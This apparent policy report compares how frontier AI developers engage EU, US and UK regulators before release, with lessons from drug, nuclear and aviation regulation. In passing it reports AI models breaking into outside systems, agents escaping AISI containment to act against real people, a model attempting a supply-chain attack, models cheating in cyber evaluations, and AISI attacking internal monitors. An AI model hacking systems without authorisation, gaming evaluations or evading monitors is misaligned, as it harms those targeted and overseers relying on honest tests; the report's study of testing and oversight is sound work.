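| Week 16 | Releases the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report |
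| Every six months after that | Updates the report if the model is among its most capable |
| Every twelve months after release | Checks whether the framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it |

Pre-training takes about 11 days in this example, so the office receives the framework early in post-training.

The framework can give the office earlier warning than a notification does. For each major risk, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. One tier for cyberattacks, for example, might cover models that can break into a well-defended network without human help. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Officials could learn that a company expects such a model in nine months, long before it has a training run to notify them about.

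The framework must also explain whether input from governments affects the company's decisions to develop or release a model, and by what process. Officials can therefore read the framework to check whether the company has a way of acting on their advice.

The company chooses when to run the quick evaluations during training, for example each time training compute doubles. It does not have to send the results to the office straight away. These tests are a good time for informal contact because they provide the first direct evidence of what the model can do.

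### The Model Report

The company itself decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, and the Model Report has to justify that decision. The report includes:

- how the company built the model and how it expects people to use it, including to develop or supervise other models
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would invalidate that judgement
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
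- the safety and security measures, and the limitations of the safety measures
- any available reports from independent evaluators
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

The office must have the report by the time the company releases the model. The company can take up to 15 more business days if it promptly sends an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must justify accepting the risks but need not include the full evaluation results. The public could therefore use a model for three weeks before the office sees those results.

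A company can keep its commitments under the Code and still deliver its report on the day of release, which leaves officials no time to read it first. They may then discover a problem on launch day. If the company informally shares early results, officials have a chance to object while the model is still easy to change.

After release, signatories must update the report if something, such as a serious incident, undermines their reasons for accepting the risks. If they plan a change that would undermine those reasons, they must finish the update before releasing the change. They can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

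Incidents have separate deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days to report a death. They then update the office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one.

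*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. Companies that have not signed must show that they comply with the Act in another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that it may send them more requests for information and for access to their models, because it will know less about how they work.

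### Compliance dialogues and the signatory taskforce

The AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers since August 2025, in which it discusses how they assess and reduce systemic risks and tries to improve their practices. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the dialogues as a "first tool of choice" for checking compliance. The office planned to continue them, and perhaps hold more, after it gained its enforcement powers, and to use those powers where dialogue was not enough.

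The Commission does not disclose how many dialogues it has held, with which companies, or what any company changed as a result. The dialogues may have improved safety practices, but there is no public evidence to check this against.

The office also meets signatories as a group. In early 2026 it announced a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs and which most signatories have joined. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that members discuss how to apply the Code and can comment on draft guidance. The office must call at least one meeting a year. It has published the list of members and promised to publish summaries of the meetings without commercially confidential material.

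The taskforce had met four times by 17 July 2026. At the fourth meeting, the office discussed clauses that let a company change its safety approach if a competitor releases a capable but potentially unsafe model. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. This guidance was useful to any company with such a clause in its framework, and it came two weeks before the Commission could start issuing fines.

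The taskforce is better suited to general questions about the Code than to discussion of an unreleased model, since the other members are competitors. Plans and test results belong in the separate dialogues. Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, cannot join the taskforce.

### From dialogue to formal requests

Accounts of the first year differ. Mätzler found the office very cooperative, while an AI Office official complained in March 2026 that larger providers were hesitant to share information. Bertuzzi reports that this hesitancy extended to the summary of training data, which the Act requires providers to publish. Both accounts can be true, because a cooperative regulator may still get little information from companies it cannot fine. Most of the largest American developers had signed the Code by then, so signing it did not guarantee openness.

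The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", although Mätzler thought they were less simple than the title suggests. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

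The requests required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said that the office had contacted developers that had not published a training data summary or had ignored its informal questions about copyright. The office also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release.

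Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider because it had already had a very close dialogue with some in recent months, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. Informal cooperation therefore seems to have spared some companies a formal request, while ignoring informal questions led to one.

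OpenAI and Anthropic came under pressure despite their contact with the Commission after their models broke into other organisations' systems in July. At a briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was in close contact with both companies. He also said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to specific incidents before.

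In October Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office sent these requests after the two companies' voluntary disclosures proved inadequate. The August letters covered the same subjects, so she may have been referring to them.

The episode suggests that voluntary disclosure after an incident does not always give a regulator what it needs. It is weaker evidence about cooperation during training, because these companies were explaining something that had already gone wrong. Neither the documents nor the office's reasons for rejecting them are public.

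### The powers behind the dialogue

The AI Act gives the Commission four main powers over providers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out most of the work.

| Power | What it allows | When it is likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | When informal questions go unanswered |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model through an API or other technical means, including its source code | When documents are insufficient, or the Scientific Panel issues an alert |
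| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When an evaluation or other evidence shows a serious problem |
| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When a provider breaks the rules or obstructs the other powers |

A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

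The Commission can also fine providers for how they respond to its requests, even if their models are safe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that ignoring an information request, sending incomplete or misleading answers, or refusing access for an evaluation can lead to a fine. According to Euractiv, the Commission can first repeat a request that a company has ignored, then fine the company if it ignores the second one.

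The Act also provides for a structured dialogue, which is more formal than a conversation during training. The AI Office can start one before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. If, during a dialogue about corrective measures, a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. A developer should therefore know which kind of dialogue it is in before it makes such an offer.

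### Who reads the reports

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's powers began. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 across all the teams implementing the Act. They also worried that nobody at the office had the job of following frontier developments, because staff constantly had urgent deadlines.

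If ten providers each had two models that needed updates every six months, the office would receive 40 updated Model Reports a year, more than one for each member of the evaluation unit. Each report could contain results from dozens of tests. The same people may also have to read incident reports, hold dialogues and run evaluations. Since August the office has had other work, including enforcing the Act's bans on certain harmful AI systems when the same company provides both the system and its underlying model.

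In August the office began recruiting 40 contract staff, which would bring its total to about 165, according to the news site Forkast. The new posts include lawyers, paralegals and operations specialists as well as technical experts, so the evaluation unit will gain fewer than 40 people. The office's new lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI systems.

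A small staff limits what the AI Office can achieve through informal cooperation. If nobody has time to study the early test results a developer offers, the developer may get no useful reply before launch. Having few staff also makes cooperation more valuable to the office, because a developer that explains its own results saves officials work. But officials who rely on that explanation are in a weak position to question it.

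### What a developer gains by talking early

The main benefit of informal cooperation is time, because a developer that learns during training which evaluations the office expects can still schedule them. Under the Code, a company can submit its Model Report late only if the office believes it is acting in good faith, and a history of open discussion would help show that. The European Commission also promises signatories more predictable enforcement and less administrative work, because it will concentrate on whether they follow the Code. It may also reduce a fine to reflect the commitments a company has carried out.

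These benefits come mostly from signing and following the Code, so a company that sent every document on time but said nothing informally could still receive most of them. The best evidence that informal contact itself helps is Virkkunen's remark that close dialogue had spared some providers the August safety questions. This evidence is limited because she did not say how much those providers had disclosed or how long the dialogues had taken.

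### What a developer risks

The AI Office both gives informal advice and investigates breaches. The guidelines contain no promise that it will disregard what it learns in informal talks when it decides whom to investigate. If a developer admits during training that its security is weak and then releases the model without fixing the problem, officials will already know about the weakness and can ask about it.

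This may discourage frank conversation, but if the office promised to ignore such admissions, a company could mention a serious problem early to prevent the office from acting on it. The guidelines do not offer a narrower promise that might work better, such as not seeking a fine for a problem that a company discloses during training and fixes before release.

Informal contact can also affect legal deadlines. A developer that tells officials in March that its next model will probably pass 10^25 FLOP cannot easily claim in May that it has just found out. It should send its notification before or soon after that conversation.

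Plans change during training, and a developer might worry that officials will treat an early forecast as a commitment. The Code addresses this by stating that the office will understand information about future developments as subject to change. The developer still needs to keep track of what it has said. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to check that their compliance documents are consistent with one another and to set up procedures to answer formal requests. It would make sense to include notes of informal meetings in that check, because officials can compare them with later answers.

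### Whether informal advice binds the regulator

Informal advice from the AI Office mostly does not bind the Office. Even the Commission's published guidelines leave each case to individual assessment, and an official's opinion in a meeting has less weight than the guidelines.

The EU law principle of legitimate expectations gives some protection to companies that rely on an authority's assurances. The assurance must be precise, unconditional and consistent, and it must come from an authorised source and comply with the law. An official who says that an evaluation plan "looks reasonable" has not given that kind of assurance. A written answer to a specific question, based on complete information, would be stronger evidence but might still not meet these conditions.

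A developer can get a formal decision on whether its model has systemic risk by contesting the classification. It has no equivalent procedure for asking whether an evaluation is good enough or a security measure strong enough, which are the questions most likely to come up during training. Following the Code provides partial assurance, because the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that doing so is an adequate way to show compliance, though not that any particular company follows it.

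Advice about the AI Act also has no effect on other laws. The guidelines expressly exclude liability, so a company that followed the office's advice could still face a claim from someone its model had harmed. A business that builds products on the model could also file a complaint with the office despite the earlier advice, though that advice would probably make the office less likely to impose a large fine.

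### How confidentiality works

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Officials may request only what they strictly need, must keep it secure and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Code applies the same article to everything signatories send under the safety chapter.

The protection is less explicit for documents that a developer shows officials in an informal meeting. The European Commission promises confidentiality for data it obtains through supervision, investigation, enforcement and monitoring. It discusses informal cooperation in the same part of the guidelines, under the heading of supervision, so the promise very probably covers such documents. A cautious developer could mark them as confidential and ask the AI Office to confirm in writing that the promise applies.

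Signatories cannot redact the framework they send to the office, and they can redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. This exception could matter for American developers that test whether a model knows classified information about nuclear weapons. Signatories publish only summaries of the two documents, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

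Journalists and campaigners can request Commission documents under the EU's law on public access. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest. Information that a developer shares with the AI Office is therefore well protected, but it could still be released.

The same confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the office is doing its job. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that after the July breach, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response "has been silence". OpenAI informed the office about the breach, but the Alliance could not see what officials did with the information.

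## Voluntary testing by the US and UK governments before release

The US and UK governments usually rely on a developer's consent to test its model before release. This testing does not depend on a compute threshold, so it can include a very capable model trained with little compute. However, a developer can refuse access, and it decides for itself whether to release the model.

### The agreements with the two institutes

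CAISI, the US testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI plan. Doolpa (2026) reported that these were with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024.

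The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, because testers can't tell whether a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to help with one. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a government group that works on AI and national security. Some of the work can happen on classified systems. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. In its announcement, CAISI did not say what it found or how long before release the testers got access.

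By February 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun testing models before their release. That April, it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. The two bodies published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December.

AISI also works with individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic collaborate with it on model security, and Google DeepMind signed a new research memorandum with the institute in December 2025. Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with it on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI.

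Some of this access goes beyond nearly finished models, to systems that an outsider with only a public API could not test. AISI has tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against its developers' intentions. In July 2026, AISI described its attempts to defeat the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally.

### Review of models still in development

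On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created another voluntary route, for models with advanced hacking abilities. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists what the order invites developers to do:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model"
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
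- work with officials to choose the partners who get early access

The invitation to ask about an unfinished model is the closest current American equivalent to the EU's notification during training. An EU provider can compare its compute estimate with a published number, but an American developer has to ask. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials set the threshold for a covered model through a classified process that measures cyber abilities. They need a working model to measure, so they probably cannot give a firm answer before training is well advanced.

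The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, which may be some time before public release. If the partners have the model for a month, officials could first see it two months before the public does. However, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the cut to 30 as a victory for the AI industry.

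The order says that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, Fortune (2026) reported.

Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, but the administration kept the result confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president on 9 September to publish it. They supported the effort to make AI safe but said the process for reviewing frontier models must be public.

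### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

AISI has published more detail about its cyber tests than about most of its other work with developers. In these tests, a model tries to break into a simulated computer network called a cyber range. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI limited the attempts by the amount of text the model could process, up to 100 million tokens, rather than by time.

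OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the simulated network had no active defences, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would fare against a company whose security staff were watching. AISI concluded that hacking ability was increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer that was not trying to improve its model's hacking ability may not realise that it needs a cyber test.

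Anthropic chose to limit Mythos to a small group of partners, including large technology companies and banks. There is no clear evidence that AISI's findings prompted this decision.

### Testing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for the model to find. AISI's cyber team wanted to know whether a model could discover its own way into a well-designed company network (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

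| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

AISI tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later, on 17 November, along with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and safeguards. The public learned of the tests two weeks after release, when AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December. It is less clear whether AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on this range before or after that model's release.

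The test measured what the models could do under favourable conditions. AISI ran it with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the simulated network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns against concluding that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

The result still matters for judging OpenAI's own risk assessment. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems. AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models.

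### What developers changed

It is hard to trace a particular change in a model to a government test. NIST says its agreements lead to "voluntary product improvements" but gives no example in its announcement. OpenAI reports that it used internal and external testing to find and block ways around GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, but external testers can include companies and academics as well as governments. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had the Zero Energy results before it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, or changed anything because of them.

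OpenAI made some of its largest known changes after its own tests. While Astra was still unreleased, the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating and increased its testing of safeguards and security. It also paused a large reinforcement-learning run, which it restarted on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI published this information voluntarily, and it is the kind that early engagement is meant to reveal.

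The clearest change a government obtained came through export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to technology. On 12 June the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of cybersecurity concerns, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It came after the models had launched, and Anthropic took both offline.

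The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general use with extra safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to a less capable model. Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations the government had approved. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce. The changes to Fable 5 were therefore part of a settlement after a ban, not simply a response to testers' advice.

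### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). At the announcement, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

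The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed dates with the companies on 3 December. The table follows the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
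|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines are modest. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, since the audit itself has no deadline. The board meeting is only an aim. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the whole accord nonbinding.

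The accord adds little contact between companies and the government while a model is in development. The safety team and the board committee belong to the company, and the company chooses and pays the auditor. None of the dated commitments requires a company to announce a training run, share test results with officials or give CAISI a model. But the task force's meetings give officials a regular chance to ask about future models, and they will be able to learn from the published plans which controls to ask about.

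An auditor whose contract covers models in training could find a problem months before a government tester gets access. The government would benefit only if the company or the auditor told it about the problem.

The group of companies that signed the accord also differs from the group with testing agreements. Microsoft has agreements with both institutes but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not among the five developers named as CAISI's partners.

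### What can go wrong with voluntary testing

A developer can stop cooperating at any time, and might do so because it dislikes a finding or wants to release a model before a competitor does. A government can change course too, as CAISI's renegotiated agreements show. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a provider that refuses access for an evaluation.

Testers do not need permission to examine a model whose weights are public. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. The finding was useful to defenders, but a test done after the weights are public comes too late to affect the release.

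The time for testing can be very short. AISI had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The 12 runs must have taken more than 120 hours in total, so AISI evidently ran several at once. Parallel runs do not speed up the work that people have to do. AISI found in July that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so its staff need time to read what a model did as well as to record whether it succeeded. After the Astra tests, OpenAI had four days before launch to respond to anything AISI found.

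A short test can also underestimate a model's abilities. AISI has shown that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute, so testers who stop at a fixed limit may miss what a patient attacker with a larger budget could do after release.

Neither institute can stop a release, whatever it finds. The Fable 5 episode shows that the US government has other powers, such as export controls, but that they are clumsy. Export controls normally restrict who may use a technology rather than set safety requirements for it. The Commerce Department intervened only after Anthropic had launched its models, and customers then lost access for more than two weeks.

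Developers may also keep working on a model after the testers have finished, so a government that has seen only the earlier version could underestimate the later one. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the version AISI had tested earlier. A difference of that size over ten attempts could easily be due to chance, but the newer version also completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, so the improvement was probably real.

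The public version of a model can also be more restricted than the one tested, because testers often examine a model without the safeguards it will have on release. This is a sensible way to measure the model's abilities, but it does not show how easily a user could get past the safeguards. Testers have to examine those separately, preferably in the form the developer will release.

Testing before public release can also come too late to inform decisions about internal use. CAISI's agreements refer to evaluation before models become publicly available, so a developer's employees could already have been using a model for weeks when the government first tests it. OpenAI says it ran an alignment evaluation on GPT-6 Astra before employees could use the model, and that a bad result would have blocked internal use.

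Government testing also carries risks, because a developer that hands over a model without safeguards has to trust the testers to contain it. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI failed to contain AI agents it was testing, and they took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on. It also disclosed the incident and tightened the security of its tests.

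### The case for relying on agreement

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to how much access it has given AISI, which says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Few public bodies could have learned as much from documents alone. AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra in four days because it had already spent months building the range and had experience with earlier models.

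Voluntary testers can also change their methods quickly. Between April and November 2026, AISI moved from testing on a weakly defended network to testing on one with no planted weakness. A law that named The Last Ones as the official test would soon have been out of date. A law could avoid this by requiring access and letting the regulator choose the tests, as the EU's does. Flexibility is therefore a stronger argument against writing detailed tests into law than against requiring access by law.

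The candour argument is that companies share more with an institute that cannot punish them. Anthropic and OpenAI have given models without cyber safeguards to AISI, and AI companies have let it attack their internal monitors. A company that expected a fine for every weakness might offer only what the law required. Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the June order promises to protect confidentiality and intellectual property, which should make companies more willing to share.

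Access to Mythos seems to support this argument only weakly. AISI published its test of the model in April 2026, two months before the European Commission got Anthropic's agreement on access. But the Commission was also relying on Anthropic's goodwill at the time, so the difference may have had more to do with AISI's expertise and its existing relationship with Anthropic than with the lack of a legal duty.

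It is also unclear how voluntary the American arrangements are. Around the time of the ban on Anthropic's models, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A company that has seen a competitor lose access to its foreign customers has a strong reason to agree to such a request. Ropes & Gray describes the June order as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. Some of the cooperation that supporters attribute to trust may therefore come from fear of what the government could do if a company refused.

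## What early contact has achieved in drug, nuclear and aviation regulation

Governments have tested frontier AI models for only about three years and have kept most of the details confidential. Regulators of drugs, nuclear reactors and aircraft have been meeting developers before a product exists for much longer. All three can refuse to approve the product, which no AI regulator can do, so their record shows what early contact can achieve under more favourable conditions.

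### Drugs

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application, or IND. The application covers the drug's toxicity in earlier studies, its formulation, the proposed dose and the plan for the trial. If important information is missing, the FDA puts the application on hold, and the trial cannot start until the company provides that information.

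A company can reduce this risk by asking for a pre-IND meeting. These meetings are optional, and the FDA tries to hold them within 60 days of a request, according to NIH, the US government's medical research agency. The company sends its questions and a packet of background documents at least four weeks before the meeting. The FDA expects the packet to include plans for animal and human studies, so officials can comment on a study before the company pays for it. The FDA usually accepts only one such meeting for each drug and intended use, according to NIH's *Pre IND Meetings FDA* (2023).

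Contact can continue during the trials. The FDA's Fast Track scheme offers more frequent meetings to developers of drugs that might meet an unmet medical need. Under the Breakthrough scheme, FDA officials help design trials for drugs that early data suggest are much better than existing treatments.

In 2013 the FDA reviewed all the new drugs it had approved between 2010 and 2012 and found that average clinical development was more than three years shorter for those with an early, pre-IND meeting. For drugs that treat rare diseases the difference was six years, about half the total. Pariser, an FDA official who worked on rare diseases, presented this as strong support for early communication, but acknowledged that many other factors affect development time.

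Those other factors make the figures hard to interpret. Companies chose whether to meet the FDA, and the ones that did may have been better organised or had more promising drugs. The comparison also leaves out every drug that failed, and the choice of approval years could distort it. A drug approved in 2011 after 15 years of development started in 1996, while one that took six years started in 2005. If pre-IND meetings became more common over that time, the faster drugs would be more likely to have had one, even if the meetings did nothing to speed up development.

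The European data cover approval rates rather than speed. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives developers scientific advice on their planned trials. *Improving Interactions Between Health Technology Assessment Bodies and Regulatory Agencies* cites an analysis of applications from 2008 to 2012, which found that 85% of those that had received and followed early advice won authorisation, compared with 41% of those that had not.

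The gap is large, but weaker applicants may have been less able to follow the advice, because doing so takes money and a drug that can pass the recommended trial.

Self-selection can also make advice look less useful than it is when companies that sought it are simply compared with those that didn't. Among 96 applications for cancer drugs in *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs*, 18 companies never asked the EMA for advice, and most of their products were not new in their class. These companies may have skipped the advice because they already knew what the agency wanted.

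More contact does not always go with faster development. *FDA Facilitated Regulatory Pathways* measured the median time from IND to approval:

| Drugs | Median time |
|---|---|
| No special scheme | 2,513 days |
| Any special scheme | 2,620 days |
| Fast Track only | 2,981 days |
| Breakthrough, with priority review and accelerated approval | 1,624 days |

Fast Track drugs may be harder to develop, and the quickest group also had a shorter review and easier evidence requirements. The drug studies therefore make it plausible that early contact helps, but they do not show by how much.

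The FDA now considers a single meeting too little for complex products. Mikhail's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* says that companies unsure of the requirements submit too much data because they fear a clinical hold. The FDA plans a pilot in which it would comment on each part of an application as the company finishes it.

### Nuclear reactors

A company needs permission from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a commercial reactor and again to operate it. NRC's *Advanced Reactor Landscape Commission Meeting* (2026) lists several ways to discuss a design with NRC staff before applying. The agency's response depends on which one the company chooses.

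| What the company does | What the NRC produces |
|---|---|
| Asks for a check of its draft application | A report on gaps |
| Submits a topical report on a method or part of the design | A safety evaluation |
| Submits a technical report or white paper | A letter with staff feedback |
| Attends a public meeting | A summary of the meeting |
| Drops in for an informal talk | No formal document |

The topical report is the most useful of these for the company, because NRC staff can rely on their safety evaluation of it when they later review the full application. In the draft paper *Pre-application Engagement to Optimize Advanced Reactors Application Reviews* (2021), NRC staff offered companies that completed a full programme of early work a review schedule at least six months shorter than the standard one. The offer depended on the company answering questions on time and not changing the design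 significantly.

TerraPower did an unusual amount of this work for its sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The American Nuclear Society's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC* reports that the company held more than 60 meetings with the NRC, wrote 15 topical reports and trained NRC staff on the design. The application itself took more than a million staff hours, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026).

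TerraPower applied for a construction permit in March 2024, and NRC staff finished their technical review in less than 18 months. The commission authorised the permit in March 2026, its first for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade (NRC 2026). TerraPower's head of regulatory affairs said that the more the staff knew in advance, the faster the reviews went.

Politics may explain some of the speed. The staff had planned to finish in August 2026, but an executive order set an 18-month limit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025) accuses the staff of putting off hard safety questions to meet that limit. In particular, the staff had not reached a final view on whether the design could contain radioactive material without a conventional containment building. They can return to this when TerraPower applies to operate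 the reactor, but adding such a building after construction has begun would be impractical.

In January 2022, the NRC refused another company, Oklo, permission to build a very small reactor called Aurora. Oklo had been in contact with the agency since 2016. In its refusal letter, *Oklo Inc* (2022), the NRC complained that these talks had barely covered two basic matters: how Oklo chose the worst accident the reactor had to withstand, and which components were essential to safety.

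NRC staff accepted Oklo's application in 2020 anyway and set aside five months to fill its gaps. They held meetings, inspected Oklo's internal documents and sent written questions. Oklo replied with two topical reports that the staff considered too conceptual to review, and its revised versions added nothing substantial. After 22 months the agency ended the review but left Oklo free to apply again. Oklo has since resumed pre-application talks with a larger design, and the NRC has given it written feedback (NRC's *Oklo Aurora Powerhouse* lists the documents).

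TerraPower and Oklo differed in more than their preparation, so the two cases cannot prove that early work decides the outcome. They do suggest that the content of early work matters more than its length, because Oklo talked to the NRC for almost four years before applying and still left the hardest questions unresolved.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency delegates some of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, known as authorised representatives, who are supposed to act in the FAA's interest. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this system in March 2017. One of the planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two flights.

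Flight-control software called MCAS contributed to both crashes. Boeing had added it because the plane's larger engines affected its stability. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

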